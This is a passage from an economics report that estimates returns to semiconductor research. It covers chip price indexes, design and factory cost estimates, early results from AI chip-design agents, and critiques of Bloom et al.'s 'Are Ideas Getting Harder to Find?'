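A different weakness of the SPEC index is that only about half of Intel's desktop chips had SPEC scores. The average launch price of those chips fell from $511 in 2000–2004 to $210 in 2010–2013, but for chips without scores it fell only from $198 to $170. Byrne and his co-authors compared the two groups with a matched-model index and found similar trends. But they also argue that this kind of index misses what happens when new chips arrive, so it can't show whether performance per dollar improved as much in new chips without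 scores as in those with them.

Other price data are inconclusive. The official price index for computers also began to fall more slowly, which Byrne and his co-authors call a new puzzle in the Newswise press release *New study suggests that rapid innovation in semiconductors provides hope*. They suspect that the computer index has measurement problems too. They also cite a study by Sophie Sun, which found that laptop processor prices fell 20 to 30 percent a year over a decade, with a slowdown after 2010.

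Intel's actual sale prices would show whether it gave hidden discounts. Sales figures for each model would let economists give less weight to old chips that few people bought. Intel releases neither, and even with both, economists would have to agree on a measure of quality.

### What the same money bought

A 42 percent annual fall in quality-adjusted prices overstates the growth in computing per dollar. In the years after 2009, the estimated premium b was about 2.6, so a chip twice as fast as another on sale at the same time cost about six times as much. The index applies the same premium to improvements over time, which turns a modest gain in speed into a large fall in the quality-adjusted price.

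The equation also gives the performance that a fixed sum buys. If the price stays the same, the logarithm of the SPEC score rises by −d/b. By this formula, the published coefficients for each pair of years imply that performance at a fixed price grew by about 51 percent a year in 2000–2004, 28 percent in 2004–2009 and 23 percent in 2009–2013. The price index shows no slowdown over these periods because the premium for speed rose while speed grew more slowly.

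These averages depend heavily on single years. Excluding the change from 2000 to 2001 lowers the first average to 31 percent, and excluding the change from 2010 to 2011 lowers the last to 15 percent. With or without those years, the growth rate, measured in doublings per year, drops by about half between the first period and the last.

Adams and Sawyer's data extend the comparison to a different test, PassMark. Among Intel's desktop processors priced between $200 and $299, the average score rose from 3,484 in early 2009 to 11,221 in late 2019, or 11.5 percent a year. Chips priced between $300 and $399 improved at the same rate. Buyers therefore got much more for their money than a 3 percent annual fall in prices suggests, but progress was much slower than in the early 2000s.

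### The official method since then

The Bureau has since adopted a hedonic method that draws on both sides' approaches. According to Adams and Sawyer, it excludes chips more than 15 months old and adjusts for performance and technical characteristics. Intel's pricing has made such a change unavoidable. In Adams and Sawyer's data, no continuing desktop chip changed price in any quarter from mid-2015 to early 2018, so a strict matched-model index would have been exactly flat throughout that period.

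Adams and Sawyer found that in the last two quarters of 2017, new chips cost about 27 percent less than continuing chips with the same characteristics. When they didn't separate new chips from continuing ones, they estimated that prices fell 2.6 percent in the quarter, with a standard error of 3.6 percentage points. One quarter of data is therefore not enough to distinguish a rapid fall from no change.

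The Bureau of Labor Statistics re-estimates its desktop model every quarter and has similar models for notebook and server processors. None of these models covers AI chips. The closest substitute is Epoch AI's estimate of price-performance.

### Telling scarcity from slower progress

Memory prices rose in 2025 and 2026. Slower technical progress can't cause this by itself. Even if research achieved nothing, a factory that made a memory chip last year could make it this year at the same cost, unless wages, materials or energy became more expensive. A rise in the price of an unchanged chip comes from higher input costs, a shortage or market power.

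A long slowdown in price declines can mislead in the same way. In Flamm's figures, DRAM prices fell 43 percent a year in the early 1980s, 25 percent in the late 1980s and 17 percent in the early 1990s, then 46 percent a year over the five years after 1995. A forecaster in 1995 could reasonably have concluded that memory researchers were running out of ideas. Flamm attributes the decade of slower declines to trade disputes that set the United States and Europe against Asian memory makers. New nodes also began arriving faster in the mid-1990s, so not all of the rebound came from the end of those disputes.

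A shortage should raise the prices of old, unchanged products as well as new ones, and widen manufacturers' margins. TSMC's expected price increase at 28 nm fits this pattern. If margins stay wide after factories have spare capacity, market power is the more likely cause.

Prices after the shortage will be better evidence about technology than prices during it. If the cost of a bit falls 15 percent a year during a three-year shortage, prices should settle about 39 percent below their pre-shortage level once competition returns. If they return to their old level instead, costs probably stalled. The flat DRAM prices of 2011 to 2016 and the flat cost per byte since then make a stall more likely for DRAM than for flash memory.

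### From prices to returns on research

In a growth model that measures progress with price indexes, the estimated return to processor research in the early 2010s depends heavily on the choice of index. One index shows prices falling 42 percent a year, which halves them every 15 months, while another shows a 3 percent annual decline, which would take 23 years to halve them. For the same growth in research, the first index implies a return about 18 times as high as the second.

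Performance at a fixed price is closer to what Davidson's model uses, and it narrows the range considerably. If accumulated research grew at the same rate throughout, halving the growth in performance per dollar would halve the return to research on desktop processors. That is substantial evidence of diminishing returns for one kind of chip, though part of the slowdown may have occurred because Intel faced weaker competition after 2010. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar for AI chips has grown 32 percent a year since the early 2010s, well above the rate for desktop processors after 2009, so the return measured on desktop processors would be a poor forecast for AI chips.

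## Estimates of design and factory costs

Cost per transistor leaves out what a company spends before it can sell the first chip. That spending has grown steeply since 2004, and people often cite it as evidence that returns to chip research are diminishing. But the published estimates differ several-fold, and even accurate ones would be hard to use as evidence, because design spending is itself research.

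### What designing a chip involves

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) describes the steps in designing a chip. Architects decide which blocks the chip will have, how much area each gets and how data will move between them. Engineers then write code that specifies what the circuits do on each clock tick. Others verify this code by simulating it on millions of random inputs, or by proving mathematically that certain errors can't occur. Design software turns the code into logic gates, places them on the chip and routes the wires between them. After final checks the company sends the layout to the foundry, a step called tape-out, and the foundry makes the masks. Meanwhile another team writes the software the chip needs.

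Verification can take up to 70 percent of the effort. It grows with the transistor count because a bigger chip takes longer to simulate and has more blocks that can interfere with one another. Companies save work by reusing their own blocks or licensing ready-made ones, such as memory controllers. In most large designs only 20 to 30 percent of the code is custom.

Wong and his co-authors estimate that chip complexity grows roughly 50 percent a year and designers' productivity about 20 percent. Effort per design therefore grows 25 percent a year (1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25) and doubles about every three years.

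The node affects design cost mainly in the later steps. Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Moonwalk*, modelled the design cost of specialised data-centre chips at eight nodes. The cost of writing and testing the code depended on the design's complexity and hardly at all on the node. Laying out a gate cost about 13 cents in labour at every node from 250 to 28 nm, but 26 cents at 16 nm, where printing layers in two passes complicated the layout. The price of a licence for the circuit that connects a chip to external memory rose from $150,000 at 130 nm to $750,000 at 16 nm.

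Masks also cost more at newer nodes, but their price depends on when a company buys them. By 2018, a 28 nm set cost half as much as when the node was new, according to Electronic Design's *The Economics of ASICs*. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance* puts the cost of a 3 nm set at around $40 million.

### The published estimates

The Gartner estimates that Flamm cites rose at least ninefold in ten years, from under $30 million in 2004. That is roughly the increase implied by the gap between complexity and productivity, since growth of 25 percent a year compounds to 9.3-fold over a decade, although Wong and his co-authors were writing about a later period.

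Most figures for newer nodes come from IBS, the consultancy behind many of the charts of rising transistor costs. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost* compares the estimates IBS published in 2014 and 2018, and Live in the Future adds a figure for 7 nm. VBsemi's *Cost Allocation in Semiconductor Chip Production* (2022) gives a later series, which executives of the chip designer Marvell showed to analysts. This series is probably from IBS too, because its 2 nm figure is almost the same as the $725 million that Shilov's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* attributes to IBS.

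| Node | Gartner | IBS, 2014 | IBS, 2018 | Shown by Marvell, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | $170M (32/28 nm) | $85M | $51M | $43M |
| 16/14 nm | $270M | $310M | $106M | – |
| 7 nm | – | – | $298M | $249M |
| 5 nm | – | – | $542M | $449M |
| 3 nm | – | – | – | $581M |
| 2 nm | – | – | – | $724M |

The estimates for 28 nm differ by a factor of four. IBS also cut its figure for 16/14 nm by two-thirds in four years. Either the first estimate was too high or designs got much cheaper as engineers learned the node, and Semiconductor Engineering treats the question as open. Between the last two columns, the figures for 28, 7 and 5 nm all fell by 16 or 17 percent. A change in some assumption common to every node would explain this better than learning would, because engineers had far more left to learn about 5 nm than about 28 nm.

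These revisions also make the trend look steeper than it was. In the 2018 column, a 5 nm design costs five times as much as one at 16/14 nm. But by then the older node had been in use for four years, while 5 nm was not yet in use. The 2018 estimate for 5 nm is only 75 percent higher than the 2014 estimate for 16/14 nm, made when that node was new.

### What the estimates assume

Shilov says the $725 million covers a fairly large 2 nm chip designed without AI tools by a company that owns no earlier designs and develops everything itself. Software accounts for about $314 million and verification for $154 million, together nearly two-thirds of the total.

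Few companies start from scratch. An executive at Siemens, which sells chip design software, told Semiconductor Engineering that a company like Nvidia or Qualcomm takes an existing architecture, improves it during the move to a new node and then develops a family of chips from it. If such a company can reuse three-quarters of its software and verification work, the cost of those two items falls from $468 million to $117 million, and the total falls from $725 million to $374 million. If it sells four chips based on the same software, the cost per design is lower still.

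Companies' actual spending varies even more than the estimates. Khazraee and colleagues calculated $8.6 million for a 16 nm neural-network chip, less than a tenth of the lower IBS figure for that node. Their chip repeats one small design many times, so engineers have to lay out only about 1.5 million gates. SemiAnalysis reports working with several start-ups that developed 7 nm chips for $50 million to $75 million each, including software. Innovium, which made chips for network switches, raised $402 million and still had $145 million when Marvell bought it in 2021. It therefore developed three generations of chips with any revenue it had plus about $257 million of investors' money, which is less than IBS's 2018 estimate for a single 7 nm design.

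Other companies have spent far more than IBS estimates. The phone maker Xiaomi had put over 13.5 billion yuan ($1.9 billion) into its 3 nm XRing O1 processor by April 2025 (China Daily, *XRing O1 result of $1.9b investment by tech major seeking semiconductor edge*, 2025). That paid for four years of work and a semiconductor team that had grown to 2,500 people and will also design later chips. The first tape-out cost about 1 percent of the total, or $20 million (DIGITIMES, *How a US$20M TSMC tape-out led to Xiaomi's 3nm breakthrough*). In an interview, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the research and development cost of Blackwell at $10 billion (TechRadar, *Nvidia's fastest AI chip ever could cost a rather reasonable $40,000*).

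Semiconductor Engineering concludes that no chip has ever cost as much as the published numbers, because no design starts from scratch, but that the numbers are the right order of magnitude for the most advanced designs. The order of magnitude seems right. Whether any chip has cost that much depends on what counts as part of the chip, since Xiaomi's total includes building a design team and Nvidia's covers a whole platform.

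### Factories

IBS estimates that a 2 nm factory with a capacity of about 50,000 wafers a month costs around $28 billion, compared with $20 billion for a 3 nm factory of similar size (Tom's Hardware, *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab*). TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag* attributes the difference to the extra EUV machines that 2 nm production requires.

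That explanation can't account for the whole increase. $8 billion would buy 40 machines at around $200 million each. Even if each machine printed only 100 wafers an hour and ran 80 percent of the time, 40 of them could print about 46 additional layers on every wafer. SemiAnalysis puts the total for an advanced chip at a little over 60 layers, so either other equipment accounts for much of the increase or the estimate is too high.

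Older factories were far cheaper. *Nanomodular Electronics* (2023) gives about $100 million for a new 180 nm plant and $10 billion for a 5 nm one, but doesn't state the capacity of either. The IBS figures include capacity, so they can be converted to a cost per wafer. If the cost of the factory is recovered over five years at full output, it is spread over 3 million wafers, which comes to about $9,300 per wafer at 2 nm and $6,700 at 3 nm. After TSMC's 15 percent gain in density, the factory cost per transistor is about 22 percent higher at 2 nm than at 3 nm. At half output, the cost per wafer doubles.

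Customers pay for the factory in the price of each wafer, so the cost per transistor already includes this increase. A foundry can also spread the cost of a plant across many customers. TSMC had sales of $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so a $28 billion factory costs less than two months of its revenue.

### Who can afford the newest node

A design cost, unlike a factory, usually falls on one company. *Mozart* (2025), a paper on building specialised chips from reusable dies, uses the standard formula:

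cost per chip = recurring cost + one-off cost / number of chips

The table applies it to a design that costs $500 million. It uses $35,000 as the price of an AI chip because Fortune (2024) reported an estimated price of $30,000 to $40,000 for Nvidia's Hopper chips, the family that includes the H100. The $100 chip is a hypothetical cheaper product.

| Chips sold | Design cost per chip | Relative to a $35,000 AI chip | Relative to a $100 chip |
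|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $5,000 | 14% | 50 times the price |
| 1 million | $500 | 1.4% | 5 times the price |
| 10 million | $50 | 0.14% | half the price |

Nvidia's own figure for Blackwell, $10 billion, is twenty times larger but still affordable. By March 2025 the four largest cloud companies had bought 3.6 million Blackwell processors, according to NBC Miami, which notes that Nvidia counts each Blackwell chip as two. Spread over those 1.8 million chips, the $10 billion comes to about $5,600 each, or 14 to 19 percent of a price between $30,000 and $40,000. Later sales and sales to other customers reduce that share.

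Xiaomi has a harder time recovering its investment. TechNode's *Xiaomi CEO says 3nm Xuanjie O1 chip shipments surpass one million* (2026) reports that shipments of the XRing O1 passed one million in April 2026. Spread over one million chips, the whole $1.9 billion would come to $1,900 per chip, more than most phones cost. The investment makes sense only if the same team's later chips sell in much larger numbers.

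A small buyer can often spend less by staying at an older node, because chips at newer nodes cost more to design. Khazraee and colleagues calculated the lifetime cost of running neural networks on specialised servers, including hardware and electricity. For a given amount of computing, this cost fell from $100 with 40 nm chips to $44 with 28 nm chips and $18 with 16 nm chips. The design cost rose from $3.3 million at 40 nm to $4.3 million at 28 nm and $8.6 million at 16 nm.

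Moving from 40 to 28 nm adds about $1 million in design costs and saves 56 percent of the servers' lifetime cost, so it pays if that cost would otherwise exceed about $1.9 million. Moving from 28 to 16 nm adds $4.3 million and saves 60 percent, so it pays only above $7.2 million. A company whose workload costs $5 million on 28 nm chips would lose money by moving to 16 nm, even though 16 nm chips would do each calculation for much less.

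Many buyers stay on older nodes. Nodes of 40 nm and older account for nearly three-quarters of bookings, according to the *NSF Integrated Circuit Research, Education and Workforce Development Workshop Final Report* (2023). Reusing dies helps less than the share of reused silicon suggests. *CATCH* (2025) modelled a processor made of four dies, three of them already in mass production. The new die was a quarter of the silicon, but at low volumes its design cost dominated the total.

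### Does a higher fixed cost mean a lower return?

Rising design costs show that each advanced chip takes more work, but not that the work achieves less. By the growth rates that Wong and his co-authors give, an engineer does about six times as much design work as ten years earlier, but the chips are 58 times as complex. Most of the rise in cost therefore comes from attempting larger designs. The doubling in layout labour per gate at 16 nm is better evidence of diminishing returns, because the same task took more labour.

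Larger markets can also support larger fixed costs. If a design costs ten times as much and sells ten times as many copies, the design cost per chip is unchanged. AI chips have had that kind of growth, but it can't continue indefinitely. If sales stopped growing while design effort still rose 25 percent a year, the design cost per chip would double in about three years. Companies would then have to charge more, design less ambitious chips or bring out new ones less often. Progress would slow as much because of the size of the market as because of the difficulty of the engineering.

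Design is also a large part of the spending that growth models count as research input. Xiaomi's $1.9 billion and Nvidia's $10 billion are research spending, so they already lower measured research productivity. Citing the rising cost of a design as separate evidence counts the same money twice.

Cost per design is also a poor measure of total research input. Suppose ten companies each spend $30 million on a design, and a decade later only three can afford one, at $100 million each. The cost per design has more than tripled, but total spending is still $300 million. If wages and the rate of chip improvement have also stayed the same, research productivity has not fallen.

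The breakdown of design costs is still useful for deciding which spending to count as research input. In the IBS estimate for 2 nm, software accounts for 43 percent of the design cost. A model of how much research it takes to improve hardware would overstate the input if it included all of that software spending without also counting the gains from better software.

### Have AI design tools made chips cheaper to design?

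Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, which dominate the market for chip design software, all sold or demonstrated AI agents in 2026. These agents write code, run the companies' existing tools on it, read the results and try again. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* points out that all the claimed gains come from the vendors or their customers and are measured against different baselines.

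The more specific claims are modest. Fujitsu reports a 10 to 30 percent productivity gain in writing design code with a Synopsys agent, according to ETN's *AI-agentti vie suunnittelun RTL-tasolta valmiiksi piiriksi*. Futurum Group's *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC* reports that an agent developed with AMD shortened debugging by 25 to 40 percent in early use. If the cost of all verification fell by the same proportion, IBS's estimate for a 2 nm design would fall by $38 million to $62 million, or 5 to 8 percent. With design effort growing 25 percent a year, that saving would offset three to five months of growth.

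Researchers have gone further with small processors. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave an AI agent a 219-word description of a processor, and in 12 hours it produced several versions of a layout ready for manufacture, without human help. The result was about as fast as a 2011 Intel Celeron. Each layout measures 70 micrometres on a side, so an H100 has about 166,000 times the area. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents wrote the code for a more advanced processor and tested it on a reprogrammable chip, which avoids the cost of masks and most of the physical design. A person set the goals, suggested directions and approved the work.

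Large commercial chips are harder because one missed error can mean paying for new masks and waiting months for new wafers. A Siemens manager quoted in ETN's *Tekoäly tuli piirisuunnitteluun kuin tilauksesta* said Siemens had already seen projects in which AI introduced errors. According to Tom's Hardware's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*, Synopsys had more than 50 customer projects under way, with people still approving the results, and planned a general release of its newest agents at the end of 2026.

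None of these figures compares the full cost of a commercial chip with and without the agents. The saving may also be smaller than the reduction in labour, because Cadence and Synopsys intend to charge for use of the agents on top of existing subscriptions, according to *Agentic EDA and the Next Revenue Layer in Chip Design* (Bajarin, 2026). Bajarin adds that most customers were still evaluating the tools in June 2026.

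## Accounts of chip research spending against chip progress

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) compared research with progress across the whole chip industry by adding up the research budgets of the main chip and equipment companies from 1971 to 2014. They found that doubling the transistor count every two years took 18 times as many researchers at the end of that period as at the start. The same data imply that each doubling of research produced about five doublings of the transistor count, a very high return by the standards of other fields, so the 18-fold increase does not by itself prove that chip research is nearly exhausted.

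### What the four economists counted

Bloom and his three co-authors collected data on the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers worldwide. They included early leaders that are no longer household names, such as Fairchild, because leaving them out would have made early research look too small and its growth too fast. Intel accounted for only 0.4 percent of the 1971 total.

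Companies like IBM and Samsung also do a lot of research unrelated to chips. To estimate how much they spent on chip research, the economists used the share of each company's patents that concern semiconductors. In their broad count, they applied this adjustment only to conglomerates and included all research spending by dedicated chip firms. In their narrow count, they applied it to every firm. The choice makes a big difference for Intel, whose semiconductor share fell from 75 percent of its patents in 1970 to 8 percent in 2010.

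They then divided each year's spending by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, although some of it paid for equipment. The blog Nintil quotes the wage figures from their dataset, $48,450 for 1995 and $92,898 for 2015. A budget of $1 billion therefore counts as about 20,600 researchers in 1995 and about 10,800 in 2015. Dividing by consumer prices instead would have made a team of constant size look like a growing research effort whenever its pay rose faster than prices.

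They measured progress by the number of transistors on a processor, which they assumed grew at a constant 35 percent a year. This rate is continuously compounded, so the count doubles every two years and rises 41 percent from one year to the next.

### The assumption of steady progress

With the rate of progress fixed, research productivity falls by the same factor as research input grows. Research input rose 18-fold, so productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8 percent a year, halving about every ten years. Bloom and colleagues kept the 18-fold figure in the version they published in 2020.

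This calculation doesn't account for either stall. Its result would have been the same if processors had kept getting faster after 2004 and transistors had kept getting cheaper after 2012, so the 18-fold fall can't show how the stalls affected the returns on research.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" points out that any slowdown in Moore's law would strengthen its conclusion. If the transistor count had been growing half as fast by 2014, for instance, research productivity would have fallen 36-fold. This is a good defence of the paper's main claim, which is that a fixed number of researchers can't sustain exponential growth. Many economic growth models assume that they can, and any large fall in research productivity counts against those models. But a forecaster estimating what more chip research would achieve also needs to know the size of the fall.

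### The law of motion

Charles Jones, one of the four economists, proposed a model in 1995 in which each improvement makes the next one harder. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call it the Jones law of motion:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is the level of the technology, such as the number of transistors per chip, and I is the research input in a given year. The constant θ sets the scale. The exponent β measures how quickly progress gets harder as the technology improves. The exponent λ measures how fully the contributions of researchers working at the same time add up. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is lower, progress speeds up by less because some researchers duplicate work or get in each other's way.

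Suppose that technology and research both grow at constant rates. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side must be constant too. This requires the growth of I^λ to cancel the growth of A^β exactly, or λ × (growth rate of I) = β × (growth rate of A). The return to research, r, is the ratio of the two exponents:

r = λ / β = growth rate of A / growth rate of I

For chips this gives 35 / 6.8, or about 5. If λ is 1, β is about 0.2.

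Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 3.4 for the US economy as a whole, which implies an r of 0.3. Their estimates for corn, soybeans and wheat run from 3.7 to 7.2. Chips have the lowest β they measured, except for one cotton series in which research productivity rose. They argue that research productivity in chips fell quickly because research grew so quickly, and that companies kept paying for more research because demand for better chips was growing so fast.

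The equation also connects r to cumulative research. If λ is 1, each unit of research raises A^β by the same amount, whenever it takes place. Therefore, once A is far above its starting level, A^β is proportional to all the research done so far, so doubling that total multiplies A by 2^r.

| Return to research (r) | Effect of doubling cumulative research | Extra research needed for the next doubling of A | Doubling time if research grows 6.8% a year |
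|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32-fold improvement | 15% of all research so far | 2 years |
| 2 | 4-fold improvement | 41% | 5 years |
| 1 | 2-fold improvement | 100% | 10 years |

Research productivity falls by 6.8 percent a year in every row, but the improvement from doubling cumulative research is sixteen times as large in the first row as in the last.

### How much the choice of firms affects the result

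Bloom and colleagues repeated their calculation with different ways of counting research. The last column below divides 35 by the annual fall in productivity.

| Research counted | Rise in research input, 1971–2014 | Fall in research productivity per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow count | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| Narrow count, half weight for conglomerates and newer memory makers | 11-fold | 5.6% | 6.3 |
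| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Broad count, half weight for conglomerates and newer memory makers | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel only, narrow count | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |
| Intel and AMD, narrow count | 352-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |

The largest fall in research productivity is 44 times the smallest, but the values of r differ by less than a factor of three. The Intel figure is also a poor measure of how much harder it became to improve chips, because Intel was only three years old in 1971 and the 347-fold increase mostly reflects its growth from a start-up to an industry leader.

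Nintil used the same dataset but counted only TSMC and the equipment makers, to separate manufacturing research from chip design. Their research input rose 8.11-fold between 1995 and 2015, or about 10.5 percent a year, which gives an r of 3.3 for transistor counts. TSMC was still young in 1995, so this figure has some of the same bias as the one for Intel. The narrow count took 43 years to rise 8-fold, so it grew much more slowly, although Nintil treats the two results as agreeing.

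Company performance can also distort the result. Nintil found that Intel increased its research spending 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015, while AMD increased its own 2.36-fold. Yet on one speed test, AMD's processors became six times as fast between 2016 and 2020, and Intel's only 1.5 times as fast. The two companies aren't directly comparable, because AMD started far behind and bought its manufacturing from TSMC. But an industry total dominated by Intel may partly reflect how well Intel managed its research.

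### One research series and several measures of progress

The physicist Richard Jones objects in *Eroom's law strikes again*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, that Bloom and colleagues chose the wrong measure of progress, because users want computing power and don't care how many transistors a chip has. He uses figures from a standard textbook by Hennessy and Patterson, in which annual growth in processor performance was 52 percent from 1984 to 2003, 23 percent from then until about 2011, and 9 percent from 2011 to 2014.

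The table below holds growth in research input at 6.8 percent a year and varies only the measure of progress. Growth rates are annual and are converted to continuous rates before r is calculated. The figures for desktop processors, AI chips and TSMC's prices come from the data in earlier sections.

| Measure of progress | Period | Growth per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per processor | 1971–2014 | 41% | 5.1 |
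| Processor performance | 1984–2003 | 52% | 6.2 |
| Processor performance | 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.0 |
| Processor performance | 2011–2014 | 9% | 1.3 |
| Desktop performance at a fixed price | 2009–2019 | 11.5% | 1.6 |
| AI computing per dollar | since the early 2010s | 32% | 4.1 |
| Transistors per dollar, TSMC prices | 2004–2011 | 16% | 2.2 |
| Transistors per dollar, TSMC prices | 2011–2020 | 4% | 0.6 |

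If cost per transistor stopped falling after 2012, as it did according to some estimates, r for that measure would be zero. An economist could therefore correctly calculate a return anywhere from zero to six for the same industry and research budget, depending on the measure of progress.

The return falls over time by almost four-fifths for processor performance and by almost three-quarters for transistors per dollar. These drops support the diminishing-returns reading for general-purpose processors and for shrinking transistors. The return of 4.1 for AI computing per dollar supports the closed-routes reading, although it includes some one-time gains and there is no earlier figure to compare it with.

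Assuming that research input grew at a constant rate makes part of the slowdown in processor performance look worse than it was relative to the research done. In Richard Jones's chart, the industry's inflation-adjusted research spending levels off around 2000 and rises again from 2010. He notes that growth in computing power slowed soon after growth in research spending did.

Under the law of motion, flat research spending could explain some of the fall in the return from 6.2 to 3.0, but not most of it. If research input has long grown at 6.8 percent a year, the cumulative total equals about 15 years of research at the current rate. Ten more years at that rate would raise the total by 68 percent, or 5.2 percent a year. The return for 2003–2011 would then be about 4.0 instead of 3.0.

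### Whether exponential growth is the right standard

DeLong (2017), in *Must-Read*, found it odd to call chip research "harder". By his count, chips had become 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so one more doubling added 32 million times as much density as the first one had. Bloom and colleagues estimated in an early draft that the number of researchers had grown 25-fold, and DeLong was not surprised that a step that large took 25 times as many people.

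Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, calculate research productivity using a different definition of an idea that fits the same history. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014, because the count was rising about 1.16 million times as fast with 18 times as many researchers.

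Bloom and his co-authors replied that ideas have no natural unit of measurement. They chose exponential growth as their measure because it underlies rising living standards, and they asked whether anyone believes that the number of researchers advancing Moore's law was the same in 1975 as in 2005. Guzey and his co-authors don't believe it was either, but they object that the definition of an idea determines the result.

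This dispute has little effect on r, which doesn't depend on how anyone counts ideas. When λ is 1, the percentage gained per researcher is proportional to A^(−β), and the number of transistors gained per researcher is proportional to A^(1−β). If β is between zero and one, the percentage gain falls as A grows, while the absolute gain rises. A β of 0.207 reproduces both the 18-fold fall in the percentage gain and the 64,000-fold rise in the absolute gain, so the two sides are describing the same β in different units.

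### What the input series leaves out

Erdil and colleagues consider the choice of inputs one of the main obstacles to estimating r. A count of researchers may miss useful work in neighbouring fields or the effect of better equipment, and it may include people who work on something else. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that discoveries from outside the industry may be missed, but answer that these would raise its measured research productivity, so the true fall would be even larger. However, such discoveries also inflate the estimate of r. If some of the progress in chips came from advances in other industries, doubling chip research alone would bring fewer than five doublings.

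Guzey and colleagues list errors that would work the other way. They begin with the narrow count, which reduces the rise in researchers from 18-fold to 8-fold. They then suppose that half of the remaining semiconductor research in 2014 concerned things like solar cells and sensors, which reduces the rise to 4-fold. If the average researcher also produced a quarter as many ideas, the rise disappears, and if older companies were also half as effective, research input fell by half. They call this a hypothetical exercise and think it implausible that the number of researchers stayed constant. Still, their second step alone would raise r to about 11.

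The last step matters less for a forecast. If chip companies become slower as they age, their spending does achieve less. A forecaster would want to remove that effect only if new companies or better management could avoid it.

The ratio of two growth rates can't establish that research improves chips. Erdil and colleagues tested the law of motion on Bloom's data for the whole US economy and could not reject the possibility that research had no effect on productivity. Research and productivity rise together so closely in those data that 67 years are worth only about three independent observations. The chip data are even less informative, because Bloom and colleagues assumed a constant growth rate, which leaves no variation in progress to compare with research spending. Causation may also run the other way, since successful chips fund more research. Nobody seriously doubts that research improves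 chips, but that confidence comes from knowing how engineers work.

### When growth is not steady

Dividing growth rates gives the correct r if technology and research have both grown at steady rates for a long time. Erdil and colleagues warn that the result can otherwise differ from a more careful estimate by a factor of three or more. For linear programming software, they estimated r at 1.51 by dividing growth rates and at a median of 1.08 with a statistical model that allows for uncertainty.

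The first weakness in the estimate for chips is the amount of research assumed to have accumulated by 1971. The steady-growth formula puts it at about 15 years' worth at the 1971 rate, but the integrated circuit was only about 12 years old, and research on it had started from almost nothing. If the total was only five years' worth, cumulative research rose 52-fold by 2014 instead of 18-fold. That is 5.7 doublings, compared with 21.5 doublings of the transistor count, so r falls from about 5 to 3.8.

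Earlier work on single transistors presumably helped too, and counting it would bring the estimate back up. The records of a few dozen companies aren't enough to determine how much of it to include.

Growth rates also don't determine β and λ separately, because steady growth depends only on their ratio. An r of 5 could mean that λ is 1 and β is 0.2, or that λ is 0.5 and β is 0.1. Doubling the number of researchers overnight would double the speed of progress in the first case but raise it by only 41 percent in the second. The historical record is therefore a weak guide to a rapid expansion of research by AI, even if the estimate of r is correct.

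### The ability of researchers

Research productivity may have fallen partly because of who does the research. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that the people best suited to research tend to choose it first. As the sector expands, it draws in people with less aptitude, so average output per researcher falls even if discoveries are no harder to make. They combine a growth model with data on earnings in research and other work to estimate the effect for the US economy, and conclude that researchers' average ability has fallen substantially and that much of the decline in research productivity is temporary, because it depends on the sector's expansion.

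Bloom and colleagues thought dividing research budgets by wages would account for differences in researchers' ability. If less able researchers earn less, hiring them adds less to spending and so to measured research input. The adjustment works only to the extent that pay matches ability. Guzey and colleagues give the example of Steve Wozniak, who earned $25,000 as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, the year Apple was founded. This was only 1.22 times the average for men with four-year degrees.

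If the average ability of chip researchers halved between 1971 and 2014 and wages did not reflect the decline at all, effective research input rose 9-fold instead of 18-fold, and the return would be nearly 7. The halving is only an illustration, because Ekerdt and Wu did not study chips separately. But the correction is small compared with the effect of changing the measure of progress.

A chip company that doubles its staff may have to hire less able engineers, but one that runs twice as many copies of the same AI system doesn't face that problem. An estimate of returns to research based on human researchers could therefore be too low for AI systems.

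### Returns inside firms

*The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) finds that returns to research have risen among US manufacturers. It uses confidential Census data from 1976 to 2018 to test whether factories whose owners spent more on research were more productive a year later than others in the same detailed industry. Doubling a firm's research spending was associated with about 0.7 percent higher productivity before 1992 and about 1.3 percent after 2007.

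They also estimated what an extra dollar of accumulated research adds to a firm's yearly sales. On their usual assumption that 15 percent of past research becomes obsolete each year, the estimate rose from 8.8 cents to 23.5 cents. They ask why companies would keep increasing their research budgets if research were becoming so much less productive.

The two groups differ partly because they measure different things. Each doubling of research can have the same effect even while growth per researcher falls.

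Ando and colleagues also conclude that research has been going out of date faster, which they infer partly by ruling out other explanations such as interest rates. In their account, a firm's discoveries help it more than before but also make its rivals' discoveries worthless sooner. A firm can then earn a high return on research while the industry as a whole makes little extra progress.

These figures can't replace an r of 5 for chips, because they cover all of manufacturing and their comparison removes progress shared by a whole industry, which is most of the progress in chips. They do show that firms' willingness to spend more on research is weak evidence about how fast the technology is improving.

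### The cost of the next doubling

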